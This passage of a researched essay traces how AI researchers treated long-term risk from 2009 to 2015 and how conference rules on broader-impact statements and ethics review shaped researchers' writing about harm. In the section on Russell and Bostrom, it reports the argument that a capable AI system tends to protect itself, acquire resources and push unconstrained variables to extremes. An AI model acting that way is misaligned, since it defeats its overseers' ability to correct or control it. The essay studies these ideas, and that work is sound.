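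Chalmers calls the missing claim the "proportionality thesis". It holds that increasing a system's intelligence by δ increases the intelligence of the systems it can design by δ. He had no conclusive argument that AI++ was possible and thought his case might depend largely on this thesis. He was mildly disappointed that none of his commentators concentrated on it.

McDermott also based an objection on the standard assumption in computer science that some problems have answers that are easy to check but infeasible to find. He required each improved program to quickly solve every problem of a given size in such a class, which the assumption rules out. Muehlhauser and Salamon replied that an intelligence explosion requires only a program that vastly outperforms people, and McDermott agreed. He also thought environmental catastrophe and nuclear war were more important to discuss. Chalmers answered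 that if the chance of an intelligence explosion within a century was even 1%, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it.

Chalmers was replying to 26 commentaries. He counted four as wholeheartedly supportive, about eleven as sympathetic, three as mildly sceptical and about seven as wholeheartedly sceptical. Only three of the wholeheartedly sceptical commentaries engaged his arguments in detail. By his lists, six of the eight AI researchers among the commentators were supportive or sympathetic. These eight do not represent the field, because the journal had solicited the commentaries and the group included the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Scorn also came from outside engineering. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers lecture in New York and wrote, in an essay on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), that Chalmers "reads too much science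 fiction".

A careful reader in 2010 could therefore doubt the idea of an intelligence explosion without being prejudiced against moral arguments. Those doubts do not apply to Wiener's example of a bottle factory, which ruins its owner without being intelligent.

### The AAAI panel

Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, commissioned the panel as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI lists 25 members, including Tom Mitchell, Sebastian Thrun, Tom Dietterich, Barbara Grosz and the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden. Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni, who later argued publicly against worrying about distant AI, were also members. Under its terms of reference, the panel was to provide a "review and response" to fears about loss of control. The terms cite Good and Vernor Vinge, the computer scientist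 and novelist who popularized the name "singularity" for the intelligence explosion, but neither was on the panel.

Horvitz explained his reasons in The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009). He had felt that the field would eventually have to make a statement, given "the rising voice of the technorati" and the people very concerned about intelligent machines. He said that technologists were replacing religion and that their ideas resonated with the Rapture, the Christian belief that the faithful will be taken up to heaven at the end of the world.

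Nineteen panelists met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had gathered in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA. The panelists had already spent several months in discussion by email and telephone. The interim report, Horvitz and Selman (2009), *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, endorses the comparison with the 1975 meeting as a symbol of scientists' social responsibility but otherwise rejects it. The biologists had faced sudden advances and had recently halted some of their research, whereas AI had made "relatively graceful" progress, at a pace its own researchers found somewhat disappointing.

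The panel divided into three groups:

- **Pace, concerns and control.** David McAllester, who headed the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, chaired this group. It reviewed the idea of an intelligence explosion and efforts to give machines formal rules of conduct, some of which resemble the laws in Isaac Asimov's robot stories.
- **Shorter-term challenges.** Milind Tambe's group had started with a broader title, "Potentially Disruptive Advances: Nature and Timing". It recommended work on privacy, on machines that can explain their reasoning, and on smooth transfers of control between machines and people. It also warned of malware that might study its victims for a long time before acting.
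- **Ethics and law.** David Waltz's group considered who is liable when an autonomous system does unforeseen harm, and what follows when a machine appears to care about someone and does not. It wanted ethicists, psychologists and legal scholars to take part in the research.

Horvitz and Selman reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control, but also a shared sense that researchers should develop better methods for understanding and verifying what complex systems might do. Some panelists also wanted technical work to define an intelligence explosion and assess its likelihood. McAllester's group suggested telling people outside the field that these radical outcomes were unlikely, and sharing "the rationale for the overall comfort of scientists in this realm".

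The interim report does not contain that rationale. It gives no dates or probabilities and does not reject any particular step of Good's argument. When a correspondent later asked McAllester whether there had been progress in sharing the reasons, he answered that many people had supported the wording. He personally thought that nobody should dismiss the possibility of an "AI chain reaction" in the next few decades, and added, "I am trying my very hardest to make it happen."

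McAllester had said much the same in 2009 to a computer scientist, who reported it in *The Singularity* (2009), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. The chain reaction McAllester described was a computer building a better version of itself, which then does the same. He thought this could happen within a couple of decades and would definitely happen eventually. The blogger knew several panelists well and considered them reasonable, but he did not believe any of the forecast because he thought people reason in ways computers never can.

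The chair of the group that recommended reassuring the public did not share that confidence. Horvitz also told an interviewer that he had mixed feelings about the singularity. "Overall skepticism" may well have been an accurate summary of a majority view, but the report gave readers no indication that the group's chair was among the dissenters.

The meeting also made Mitchell more concerned about AI ethics. He told the *Times* that he had arrived very optimistic, thinking the predictions of Kurzweil and of the computer scientist Bill Joy were far off. He left wanting to be more outspoken, particularly about the vast amounts of personal data that companies and others were collecting. He did not say that the meeting had made him more concerned about losing control of machines.

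### Selman's account of the change

In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides, Selman later recalled that the panel generally felt the field needed careful study but no urgent action. The panelists thought the warnings, which "came from outside AI", were too alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". He wrote that a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently five years later.

Selman's main reason was that machines were beginning to see and hear. For more than fifty years, researchers had developed methods for reasoning, planning and search that assumed something else would supply the perceptions. Stanley, the robot car that Thrun's team built, drove "blind" in 2005, as Selman put it. Once perception worked, engineers could connect it to these methods. Selman also pointed to companies such as Google, Facebook and Baidu, which were investing on a scale new to the field. He admitted that the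 success of deep learning had surprised people, because its core ideas dated from the mid-1980s and many researchers had abandoned them before computers and data sets became large enough.

Selman did not attribute the change to a better moral argument. He also saw no agreement about what to do, because a technology such as face recognition is harder to contain than a laboratory experiment. He preferred safeguards that researchers could build, such as provable limits on a system's behaviour or separate AI modules that monitor a running system. Researchers might find building these interesting whatever they thought of the singularity.

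### Russell and Bostrom

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the field's standard textbook, first spoke publicly about the risk on a conference panel in 2013. In April 2014 he published a newspaper article on it with the physicists Stephen Hawking and Max Tegmark. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* followed that summer.

In November 2014, in an online discussion of "the myth of AI", Russell wrote that the main concern was "not spooky emergent consciousness but simply the ability to make high-quality decisions". By this he meant decisions expected to score well on the goal that the designer specified. But that goal may not match human values, which are very hard to pin down. A sufficiently capable system will also tend to protect itself and acquire resources, because these help it achieve almost any goal. Researchers call this tendency instrumental convergence. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI),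 which Bostrom directed, reproduced the core of Russell's argument.

Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, gave a mathematical reason for the first problem. If a system can adjust *n* variables but its goal depends on only *k* of them, where *k* is smaller than *n*, it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values because the goal doesn't limit them. For example, a car whose only goal is to reach the airport quickly may make its passengers sick. Russell compared this to the genie in the lamp, who gives people exactly what they ask for. Samuel had rejected the comparison between machines and genies in his 1960 reply to Wiener.

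Some people objected that AI would pose no conceivable risk for centuries. Russell replied on Edge that the physicist Ernest Rutherford had ruled out extracting atomic energy less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction that made it possible. The example shows that a leading expert's confidence about what is impossible may be unreliable, though one case cannot show that AI was about to make a similar leap.

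Russell also proposed research on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers what someone is trying to achieve by watching how they behave, so that nobody has to write the goal down. He argued that household robots and self-driving cars would need something like this long before anyone built a superintelligence. In his slides, he conceded that people are irrational, inconsistent and weak-willed, and that their values differ. He still saw grounds for optimism because there is a vast record of what people do and how others react to it, and he imagined moral philosophy becoming "a major industry".

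### What the deep learning researchers said

In a 2026 memoir, David Krueger, a machine learning researcher who entered the field in these years, recalls that AI researchers widely criticized *Superintelligence* and often dismissed it as "philosophy", as if that were enough to refute it. People in his circle wrote Russell off as a practitioner of "good old-fashioned AI", meaning the methods that machine learning had displaced. Krueger remembers that the three leaders of deep learning, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, all played down the risk. He says Bengio soon moved from something like "this is nonsense" to thinking that a few people should probably work on it, though other problems were more pressing.

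In statements from the time, researchers mostly described long-term risk as a distant problem. In early 2015 Ng, then at the Chinese search company Baidu, told Splinter for *The case against killer robots* that he saw no "realistic path" from current work to the machines that Hawking and Elon Musk feared. The article presents Hawking and Musk as lacking close knowledge of the technology. Ng later wrote out his best-known comparison in *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*: worrying about evil superintelligence today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars, when "we haven't even landed on the planet yet".

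By comparing the danger to overpopulation on Mars, Ng implied that it was remote and that nothing useful could be done about it yet. The first claim was common and defensible in 2015. The second is weaker, because a Mars colony would fill up slowly and visibly, giving its inhabitants time to respond, while people might not have time to respond to Good's intelligence explosion or Wiener's fast machines. Ng was also arguing against the fear that machines would turn evil, but Russell was concerned about a machine that does what it was told.

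LeCun's position was milder than Krueger's recollection suggests. A participant in the online discussion *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* summarized a video in which LeCun said that human-level AI was not near and that important issues would arise when it was near. He thought people should talk about the risk but not act on it yet, partly because the public overestimated it.

Neither man objected to the argument for being philosophical. Krueger may be remembering remarks in corridors and seminars, which are seldom written down. He was also a committed participant and still thinks none of the critiques of Bostrom was very good. His memoir is therefore better evidence of how colleagues treated the subject than of why they rejected it.

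### The open letter of January 2015

The Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, held a conference in Puerto Rico from 2 to 4 January 2015 and then issued an open letter. The first signatories included over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). They included Russell, Bostrom, the three founders of Google DeepMind, and Boden, Dietterich and Horvitz from the AAAI panel. *AI Magazine* printed the letter as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dietterich and colleagues, 2015), with Selman also among the named authors.

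The letter was much calmer than the headlines about Musk and Hawking. The version on the Future of Life Institute's website, which has gathered 11,251 signatures, begins with the steady progress of AI and its huge potential benefits, then calls for research on avoiding "potential pitfalls". It states that there are "concrete research directions that can be pursued today", and *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015), which accompanied the letter, gives numerous examples. According to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, Musk announced a donation of $10 million on 15 January for research grants to carry out the letter's programme.

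Signing the letter did not commit anyone to Bostrom's view. Anders Sandberg (2015), in *Artificial intelligence: don't be evil and make things better*, explained why he had signed, and asked who in their right mind would not want AI to be beneficial. He wrote that the field had traditionally concentrated on making AI more capable and judged systems by how well they performed a task, paying less attention to their effect on the world. He thought better methods of control made sense "even if one doesn't worry about superintelligence". The letter's broad aim helped it gain support, but also makes it poor evidence that researchers had accepted the argument for long-term risk.

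### Testing the explanations

Distrust of speculative arguments, rather than a dislike of ethics, helped keep long-term risk off the agenda. The AAAI panel gave one of its three groups to ethics and law and asked for more help from ethicists. But its members distrusted speculation about radical futures, especially when it sounded like religion or science fiction. The "philosophy" label that Krueger remembers fits this distrust better than it fits any hostility to ethics.

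Expected timelines explain more of the omission. The panel thought progress was slow, Ng and LeCun said in 2015 that human-level AI was remote, and Selman attributed the change of mood mainly to technical progress. But people who expected powerful AI soon did not necessarily want safety research. Moravec thought the machines would threaten humanity and still wanted to hurry their development. McAllester expected a chain reaction, perhaps within decades, and was trying to start it. The computer scientist Alon Halevy gave a reason for unconcern that would apply even if AGI were near. He said that making a system reasonably intelligent was so hard that making it friendly would be relatively easy.

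Selman's direct testimony supports the explanation that AI researchers distrusted outsiders. Such distrust would also explain why Russell's support helped, since nobody could say that he did not understand AI. Yet if Krueger is right, some machine learning researchers treated even Russell as an outsider because he belonged to an older school. The effect of his standing is hard to measure because he spoke out just as deep learning began to produce impressive results.

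AI researchers had good reason to be wary of grand predictions, because the field had lost funding in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s after they promised too much. The documents from 2009 to 2015 more clearly show a related fear that public alarm would hurt the field. McCarthy had worried in 1976 about what Senator Kennedy might read, and Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, asked whether anxiety about losing control of machines could lead to "a slow down or shutdown of important AI research". But Horvitz responded by setting up a century-long programme at Stanford University, with loss of control among its topics. He wanted to know whether the feared outcomes were possible, what paths might lead to them and what research would help. Fear of public alarm could therefore lead to research, although it had also contributed to the panel's advice to reassure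 people.

Researchers could have started work on long-term risk without inventing a new branch of mathematics, so the lack of a workable problem is a weaker explanation than it seems. The panel itself recommended research on verifying the behaviour of complex systems in 2009, and Russell and Ng had published algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning, Russell's favoured technique, in 2000. But until about 2014, no well-known researcher had connected such tools to long-term risk and said that the connection was worth a career.

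Krueger suggests a less flattering motive: deep learning had been an underdog for years, and its leaders had little desire to hear, just as it began to succeed, that success might be bad. This is plausible, though McAllester, at least, was not avoiding that possibility. The AAAI panel's "deep enthusiasm and optimism" would be consistent with this motive, but people who honestly expect great benefits from AI will sound just as enthusiastic.

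### Was the neglect reasonable?

In 2009, AI researchers had good reasons not to work on long-term risk. Forecasts of superintelligence had a poor record. I. J. Good's deadline for it had passed, and the safety advocate Eliezer Yudkowsky had disowned his 1996 prediction of a singularity by 2021. Robots still had very poor vision. Nobody knew what an advanced system would look like, and because many researchers had given up on neural networks, a safeguard designed then might well have suited the wrong kind of machine. The intelligence explosion hypothesis depended on the claim that gains in intelligence bring proportional gains in the ability to design intelligent machines, which its best defender could not prove. The philosopher David Thorstad, a later critic, emphasizes how ambitious the hypothesis is.

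There was also a moral case for concentrating on the present. Horvitz argued in 2014 that hospitals and carmakers were adopting useful AI too slowly, that people were dying as a result, and that the harm from these delays would probably continue to outweigh the concerns some people had raised. The panel's nearer-term worries, such as malware and the loss of privacy, were well chosen, and a researcher who followed its advice in 2009 would have done valuable work.

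These arguments justify giving long-term risk a small share of the field's effort, but not almost none, since even Chalmers's 1% would have called for a hundred people. Some of the work also did not depend on guessing the design of future machines. Russell's point about neglected variables applies to any system that optimizes a goal, and Wiener had made a similar point before most of the panelists began their careers. The advice to reassure the public is harder to defend than the choice of research topics, because scientists may ignore an unlikely danger without explaining why, but should give their reasons if they tell other people not to worry.

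By the spring of 2015, sceptics and leaders of the AI risk movement wanted similar things. *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI* (Krakovna, 2015) reports the blogger Scott Alexander's survey of prominent researchers' public statements. The sceptics repeatedly said that human-level AI was nowhere near and that banning AI research would be idiotic, and the movement's leaders agreed on both points. Both sides thought that a few bright people should start on the preliminary problems and that nobody should panic. Alexander included only prestigious researchers who had made several strong statements on the subject, so the survey left out everyone who had never commented on it.

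## What do researchers write about ethics in their papers?

Few AI researchers have made a public statement about the risks of their field, but nearly all of them write papers. Machine learning researchers publish mostly at conferences. Two of the most prestigious are NeurIPS, short for Neural Information Processing Systems, and ICML, the International Conference on Machine Learning. In 2020 NeurIPS began to require authors to discuss the effects of their work on society, and a year later it replaced that requirement with a milder one. These changes make it possible to compare what researchers wrote when nobody asked for such a discussion, when the conference required it, and when the conference only encouraged it.

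### Before anyone asked

Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022), in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, studied the 100 most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They chose influential papers over a random sample because such papers both reflect and shape a field's values. Six researchers, whose backgrounds included machine learning, robotics and philosophy, read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of each paper. They annotated more than 3,500 sentences, marking every property that a sentence presented as desirable.

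The most common value was performance, which appeared in 96% of the papers and usually meant higher accuracy than earlier methods on a standard dataset. Generalization was second (89%), meaning that a method also works on new data or tasks. Building on past work (88%), quantitative evidence (85%), efficiency (84%) and novelty (77%) followed. The annotators also looked for ethical principles and user rights taken from earlier literature. They found no mention of autonomy, justice or respect for persons in any of the papers.

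They then graded each paper on whether it connected its project to a need in society and whether it considered possible harm. Of the papers, 68% mentioned no such need, 17% named one without explaining the connection, and only 4% argued for the connection rigorously. One paper discussed harm, one mentioned it in passing, and the other 98 did not mention it. Those 98 included work on identifying people in images, swapping faces and synthesizing video, whose dangers other researchers had already studied at length.

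Judgements like these depend on the reader, so pairs of annotators worked separately on 40% of the papers. Kappa, the usual measure of agreement, is 0 when annotators agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they agree perfectly. Kappa was 0.45 for the values found in each paper, which is moderate, and 0.79 for the discussion of harm, so the finding about harm is more reliable.

Birhane and colleagues also argue that the dominant values favour those who already have power. Their clearest example is efficiency. Researchers mostly praised it for letting them train larger models on more data, which helps the companies with the most computers, and seldom for saving resources. This interpretation is more open to dispute than the counts, because a method that needs less computation also helps small laboratories, whether or not its inventors mention it.

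The papers show less about what their authors privately thought. Birhane and colleagues point out that researchers write conference papers to win over reviewers from their own community, and have little space to do it. A researcher who worried about face-swapping had no professional reason to spend a paragraph on it. The near-total absence of any discussion of harm in these papers is therefore good evidence of a norm, but weak evidence that the authors were indifferent. None of them explained the omission, so they probably did not expect a reviewer to object.

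### A proposal to change what reviewers want

In March 2018, twelve computer scientists proposed that reviewers require a rigorous account of "all reasonable broader impacts, both positive and negative". They belonged to a group for younger researchers within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the field's main professional society. They compared computer science to a medical profession that wrote only about the benefits of its treatments and never about side effects. Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues (2021) later reissued the proposal as *It's Time to Do Something*.

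Hecht and colleagues proposed that authors discuss the effects of their work in a section near the end of the paper, with citations to support it. As a first test of what was reasonable, they suggested that authors address any relevant harm that journalists had written a good deal about. Authors whose work seemed likely to do more harm than good would propose technology or policy to offset the harm. For example, the inventor of a system that parcels out small paid tasks online might argue for extending minimum wage laws to the people who do them.

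If no such remedy would suffice, Hecht and colleagues wanted reviewers to be very critical of a grant application, because taxpayers should not pay for research that hurts them. But they would still publish a sound paper even if it did net harm. They wanted the research community to judge the paper's author instead, so that someone who kept choosing antisocial projects would find it hard to get a job or a promotion, as a plagiarist does.

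One objection is that nobody can foresee how others will use a discovery. Buchanan made a similar complaint about Weizenbaum's guidelines in 1976. Hecht and colleagues answered that researchers already make such predictions whenever they promise benefits, and should make them honestly. They also said that some harms had been obvious for years, such as the effect of driverless vehicles on people who drive for a living. Their first answer is strong against researchers who advertise the benefits of their work, but weaker against theorists who promise none.

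### The NeurIPS rule of 2020

In early 2020, NeurIPS began requiring every paper to include a broader impact statement covering its "ethical aspects and future societal consequences", good and bad. The statement did not count towards the page limit, and researchers whose work was very theoretical could write that the requirement did not apply. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, point out that the conference gave conflicting information about whether papers could be rejected on ethical grounds. Its FAQ ruled out rejecting a paper solely because of its statement, but its call for papers warned that ethical considerations could lead to rejection.

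Abuhamad and Rheault (2020), in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, asked researchers how they had reacted to NeurIPS's new requirement for a broader impact statement. They circulated an anonymous survey through mailing lists, chat channels and social media. Fifty people answered, about three-quarters of whom had submitted a paper to NeurIPS that year. Most of the submitters had spent less than two hours on the statement, and 84% had written it without help from anyone but their co-authors. More than three-quarters believed that reviewers had not considered it.

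Respondents' comments included several of the attitudes that Widder and Nafus later found among engineers. One wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Another called the statement a burden on "already overworked researchers", which is a complaint about time rather than about the value of ethics. Some did not feel qualified to judge the effects of their work, and others thought their theory was so far from any application that they could only speculate. But some respondents valued the exercise because it forced researchers to reflect.

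Of the respondents, 44% thought "broader impact" was the right way to frame the requirement and 56% did not. Those who rejected the framing did not necessarily oppose ethical discussion. Abuhamad and Rheault found a general feeling that assessing impact was important, along with uncertainty about who should do it. Asked what would have helped most, 92% wanted examples of good statements. The survey had 50 volunteers from a conference that received more than 9,000 submissions, so it is useful for seeing the range of reactions but can't show how common each one was.

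### What the statements contained

In *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) collected the public statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. They assumed that anyone who wrote more than 60 words had made an attempt, and read the 361 shorter statements to find authors who had in effect declined. They counted 185 refusals, about 10% of all the papers. Some of the refusals consisted only of "Not applicable".

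The refusals came mainly from mathematical work. A quarter of the papers in theory and 24% of those in optimization had no real statement, compared with 2% of papers on applications and 1% of those on the social aspects of machine learning. That three-quarters of the theory papers had one is more surprising than the refusals, because the conference had told theorists they could decline. Authors working entirely in companies declined slightly less often than academics (7% against 11%), but the company figure rests on only eight papers.

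Most authors wrote little. The average statement was 169 words long, slightly shorter than the 191-word example the conference had given them. Ashurst and colleagues counted an average of 4.6 synonyms for "positive" and 3.6 for "negative" per statement. They call this a crude measure, because an author can describe a benefit without using any such word, for example by writing that a method could help hospitals.

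Nanayakkara and colleagues read 300 statements in random order and grouped the passages by theme, stopping when further statements added little. The most frequent subject was efficiency, in 30% of the statements, followed by bias (24%), robustness and reliability (21%) and privacy (19%). The environment came up in 10%, and jobs in 6%. Many authors discussed effects on their own field but not on society. For example, they might write that a method was more efficient without explaining who would benefit.

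The best statements were specific. One team had designed an algorithm to plan the work of community health workers, and warned that it might encourage health services to replace those workers with automated calls. Others wrote that they had only improved an existing method, so that anyone who wanted to misuse the technology could already do so. That is a reasonable argument about a single paper, although a long series of small improvements can still add up to a dangerous capability. A third group added a caveat at the end of a list of benefits. One such team conceded that armies might use any reinforcement learning method, including theirs. (In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error from rewards.)

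Theorists disagreed about whether their work had consequences to discuss. In 27 of the 300 statements, the authors wrote that their work was theoretical and therefore had no foreseeable, negative or ethical consequences. In 30 others, the authors also called their work theoretical but described possible effects or allowed that there might be indirect ones. Doing abstract work therefore did not by itself prevent researchers from thinking about consequences.

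Authors wrote less often about what anyone should do. In 24% of the statements, they named who might be responsible for preventing harm, such as the people who deploy a system, policymakers or other researchers, and sometimes themselves. In another 7%, they recommended a precaution without saying who should take it.

Birhane and colleagues had found harm mentioned in two of 100 highly cited papers, whereas nine-tenths of the NeurIPS authors in 2020 wrote something about impact. Some of the 2020 authors discussed only benefits, and their papers were everything the conference accepted rather than a selection of famous ones. But the difference is far too large for sampling to explain. Most researchers could write about the effects of their work when a conference told them to, so they cannot have been silent earlier mainly because they couldn't think of any.

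The statements had little to do with long-term risk, however. Nanayakkara and colleagues list eleven kinds of impact, and loss of human control over AI is not among them. Ashurst and colleagues found the word "safety" 202 times in the whole collection and "privacy" 403 times. The longest statement, at 4,337 words, dealt in detail with misuse, fairness and energy use. It came from the OpenAI team that built the language model GPT-3, whose members included Dario Amodei, the lead author of the 2016 agenda for safety research. NeurIPS had asked authors about the effects of their own paper, and few individual papers have an obvious bearing on whether people will lose control of machines. The rule produced a good deal of writing about AI ethics, but it was a poor test of what researchers thought about catastrophe.

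### Reasons to write little

In *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021) compared the new requirement for broader impact statements with older rules in other fields. They saw four possible benefits. Researchers know their own methods well and might notice a danger before anyone else. An early warning would give companies and governments more time to act. Writing the statement might make researchers reflect, and some might later choose different projects. A large collection of statements would show where researchers agreed and disagreed about risks.

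They also explained why authors might write as little as possible. Just before a deadline, writing a careful statement takes time away from the paper itself, and the statement hardly affects whether the conference accepts the paper. Authors may also prefer to describe minor risks, because an honest account of a serious one could harm their own interests or their employer's. A company can have legal and commercial reasons to play down a danger.

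An earlier experiment suggests that these incentives also exist outside AI. Prunkl and colleagues describe a British funding programme that required nanoscientists to list the environmental, health and societal risks of their proposed work, along with any ethical concerns. Most applicants wrote about smaller matters such as laboratory safety. Few mentioned the environment, and none mentioned future effects on society. In interviews, applicants said they had felt "out of their depth". Those who had considered larger effects had specialists from other disciplines on their projects.

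Prunkl and colleagues feared that a compulsory statement could do harm. Researchers who come to think that a short paragraph can settle the ethics of a project may take the subject less seriously. Some might resent the task and, by extension, responsible research in general. Baum had a similar worry that extrinsic measures make people comply without making them care. Abuhamad and Rheault's survey gives this worry some support, since a few respondents were plainly scornful, but it can't show whether the rule caused their scorn.

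### From statement to checklist

NeurIPS dropped the compulsory statement after one year. The 2021 program chairs, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, explained why in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*. After reading a survey of authors and consulting researchers inside and outside the field, they concluded that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more freedom in how to discuss it. They replaced the statement with a list of questions about reproducibility, limitations, research ethics and impact, including one on whether authors had discussed any potential negative effects on society.

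Under the new system, authors had to complete the checklist but could answer "no" to some questions without risking rejection for it. The chairs told reviewers to reward candour about harm and not to punish it. They also let authors discuss harm anywhere in the paper. This discussion now counted towards the page limit, which the chairs raised from eight pages to nine, though authors could still use the extra page for another experiment.

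Ethical writing fell steeply as a result. Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022), in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, searched the accepted papers of 2021 for phrases such as "societal impact" and found a discussion in 768 of them, or 32.9%. They checked a dozen of the other papers by hand and found no discussion that the search had missed. About two-thirds of the papers therefore left out impact once discussing it was optional. The page limit may explain some of the fall, since a discussion of harm had not counted toward the limit the year before.

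A third of authors did continue, many more than the two in 100 that Birhane and colleagues had found, though the checklist still reminded them of the subject. Liu and colleagues read a random sample of 231 of the discussions. In 14%, authors blamed possible harm on malicious users, and in 18% on applications they had not designed the method for. Authors proposed a way to reduce the harm in 11% of the sample and put one into practice in 2.2%, or five papers.

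NeurIPS still requires the checklist, and in 2026 it rejects without review any paper that lacks one. Authors must state whether their research conforms to the conference's code of ethics and whether they discuss both positive and negative effects on society. They may answer "yes", "no" or "n/a" and add a short justification. Reviewers can also flag a paper for a separate ethics review. Conferences on language processing use a similar list from ACL Rolling Review, their shared reviewing system, which based it largely on the 2021 NeurIPS checklist. ICML has also made research ethics a formal part of submission.

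The following three papers are only examples of how authors use these answers. *ARA* (2026), about a system that checks whether scientific results are reproducible, answers "yes" and describes what automation could mean for peer review. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026), a paper on statistical testing, answers "no" and explains that it mentions a benefit, the prevention of misleading statistics, but doesn't address any harm. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) discusses benefits but answers "n/a", and explains that its method is a tool for understanding neural networks. All three answers are short, and the conference accepts all of them.

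*Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025), a review of a neighbouring field, is more critical of the checklist. It concludes that long lists of this kind lead researchers to see ethics statements as "bureaucracy rather than ethics". It recommends giving authors an extra page for a proper statement, showing them excellent examples, and perhaps collecting the statements a week before the papers so that nobody writes them as an afterthought.

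### Did the research change?

Authors can discuss harm at length and then carry on with the same project. It was too soon after the 2020 conference for Nanayakkara and colleagues to tell whether writing a statement had influenced anyone's later work. They noticed that authors seemed to have written their statements at the end of the project, which was partly unavoidable in the first year because much of the research was well advanced when NeurIPS announced the rule.

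The best evidence comes from a third large conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), where reviewers can tick a box to flag a paper for ethics review. ICLR publishes its reviews even for rejected papers, so researchers can trace what happened to those papers afterwards. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) searched 47,893 submissions and found 2,498 with a flag, of which 1,857 had been rejected or withdrawn. They then looked for later public versions of these papers and confirmed 446 matches by reading each submission alongside its later version.

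For each pair, they found the reviewer's concern and compared the relevant parts of the two versions. In 217 cases the authors changed nothing relevant to the concern. In another 153 they mainly changed the wording, for example by adding a passage on harms or softening a claim. The authors changed their methods or procedures in only the remaining 76 cases, or 17%. Some of them removed identifying information, obtained consent or limited access to their data, and others added safety evaluations.

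The full histories of 25 papers help explain the pattern. Authors often made concessions about ethics while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left them out of the next version. Usually only one of the three to five reviewers had mentioned ethics, and the others had criticized technical points. In at least one case, the reviewer who stressed ethics had given the paper a higher score than the others had, so the ethics concern is very unlikely to have caused the rejection. Authors could also expect that reviewers at the next conference wouldn't know about the concern.

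Nishi and colleagues interviewed three of the 25 authors. One thought reviews served "mostly to filter out papers" and responded by adding a table and more metrics. Another accepted several concerns as fair but said the main criticism was about presentation. This author's team cut the disputed part and recruited 5,000 people to label more data. The third compared peer review to a coin flip. Two of the three dismissed peer review in general, so their indifference to an ethics flag may have had little to do with ethics.

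The 17% figure could be too low, because authors who abandoned a project after a flag never produced a second version. It also excludes papers that ICLR accepted after a flag, whose authors had the strongest reason to satisfy reviewers. It could also be too high, since some of the 76 teams might have made the same changes anyway. Nishi and colleagues also did not measure how often authors act on technical criticism after a rejection. If authors ignore most of that too, the result reflects how researchers treat reviewers who no longer have power over them, rather than anything specific to ethics.

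Reviewers have more influence before the acceptance decision. In 2020, according to Prunkl and colleagues, NeurIPS referred 13 technically strong papers to its ethics advisers. It rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised their impact statement or removed problematic datasets, so some authors had to change only their text. The 13 papers were a tiny fraction of the conference's submissions, and most authors had no reason to expect such scrutiny.

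Requiring researchers to write about ethics has changed what they write much more clearly than what they study. The 2020 rule produced text from people who would otherwise have written none, and much of that text disappeared when the conference relaxed the rule. This fits the view that incentives matter more than attitudes, because the same community wrote about harm or ignored it depending on what the conference required. But attitudes had some effect too, since some authors wrote two words and others wrote several pages under the same rules.

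### Asking before the work begins

A conference reviewer sees a project when it is nearly finished. By then the researchers have chosen the problem, gathered the data and run most of the experiments, so they can easily revise the text, but changing anything else is very hard. Prunkl and colleagues contrast conference review with ethics boards and funding bodies, which examine projects at the start.

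Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review makes funding for an AI project depend on whether the researchers engage with its ethical and social implications, as Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko (2025) note in *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary*. Withholding funding is a stronger sanction than rejecting a conference paper, because researchers can submit a rejected paper elsewhere a few months later but may not be able to start a project without money. The timing is also better, because someone who realizes before the project starts that a dataset would expose people's private lives can still plan to use a different one.

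Funding rules do not always make researchers candid, as the nanoscientists' lists of laboratory hazards show. Applicants want the money, and Prunkl and colleagues observe that most funders ask about public benefit in a way that gives applicants little reason to mention harm. A review like Stanford's can avoid this problem only if its reviewers ask about harm directly and know enough to recognize an evasive answer. It also reaches only the researchers who apply for that funding, whereas NeurIPS could ask its question of everyone who submitted a paper.

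### Who writes about society

The nanoscientists who thought hardest about risk had colleagues from other disciplines, and policy documents often recommend mixed teams to encourage such thinking. Markus and colleagues tested whether mixed teams account for AI research on society's concerns. They analysed 101,919 papers posted online between 2014 and 2024 in four areas: artificial intelligence, computer vision, language processing, and computers and society.

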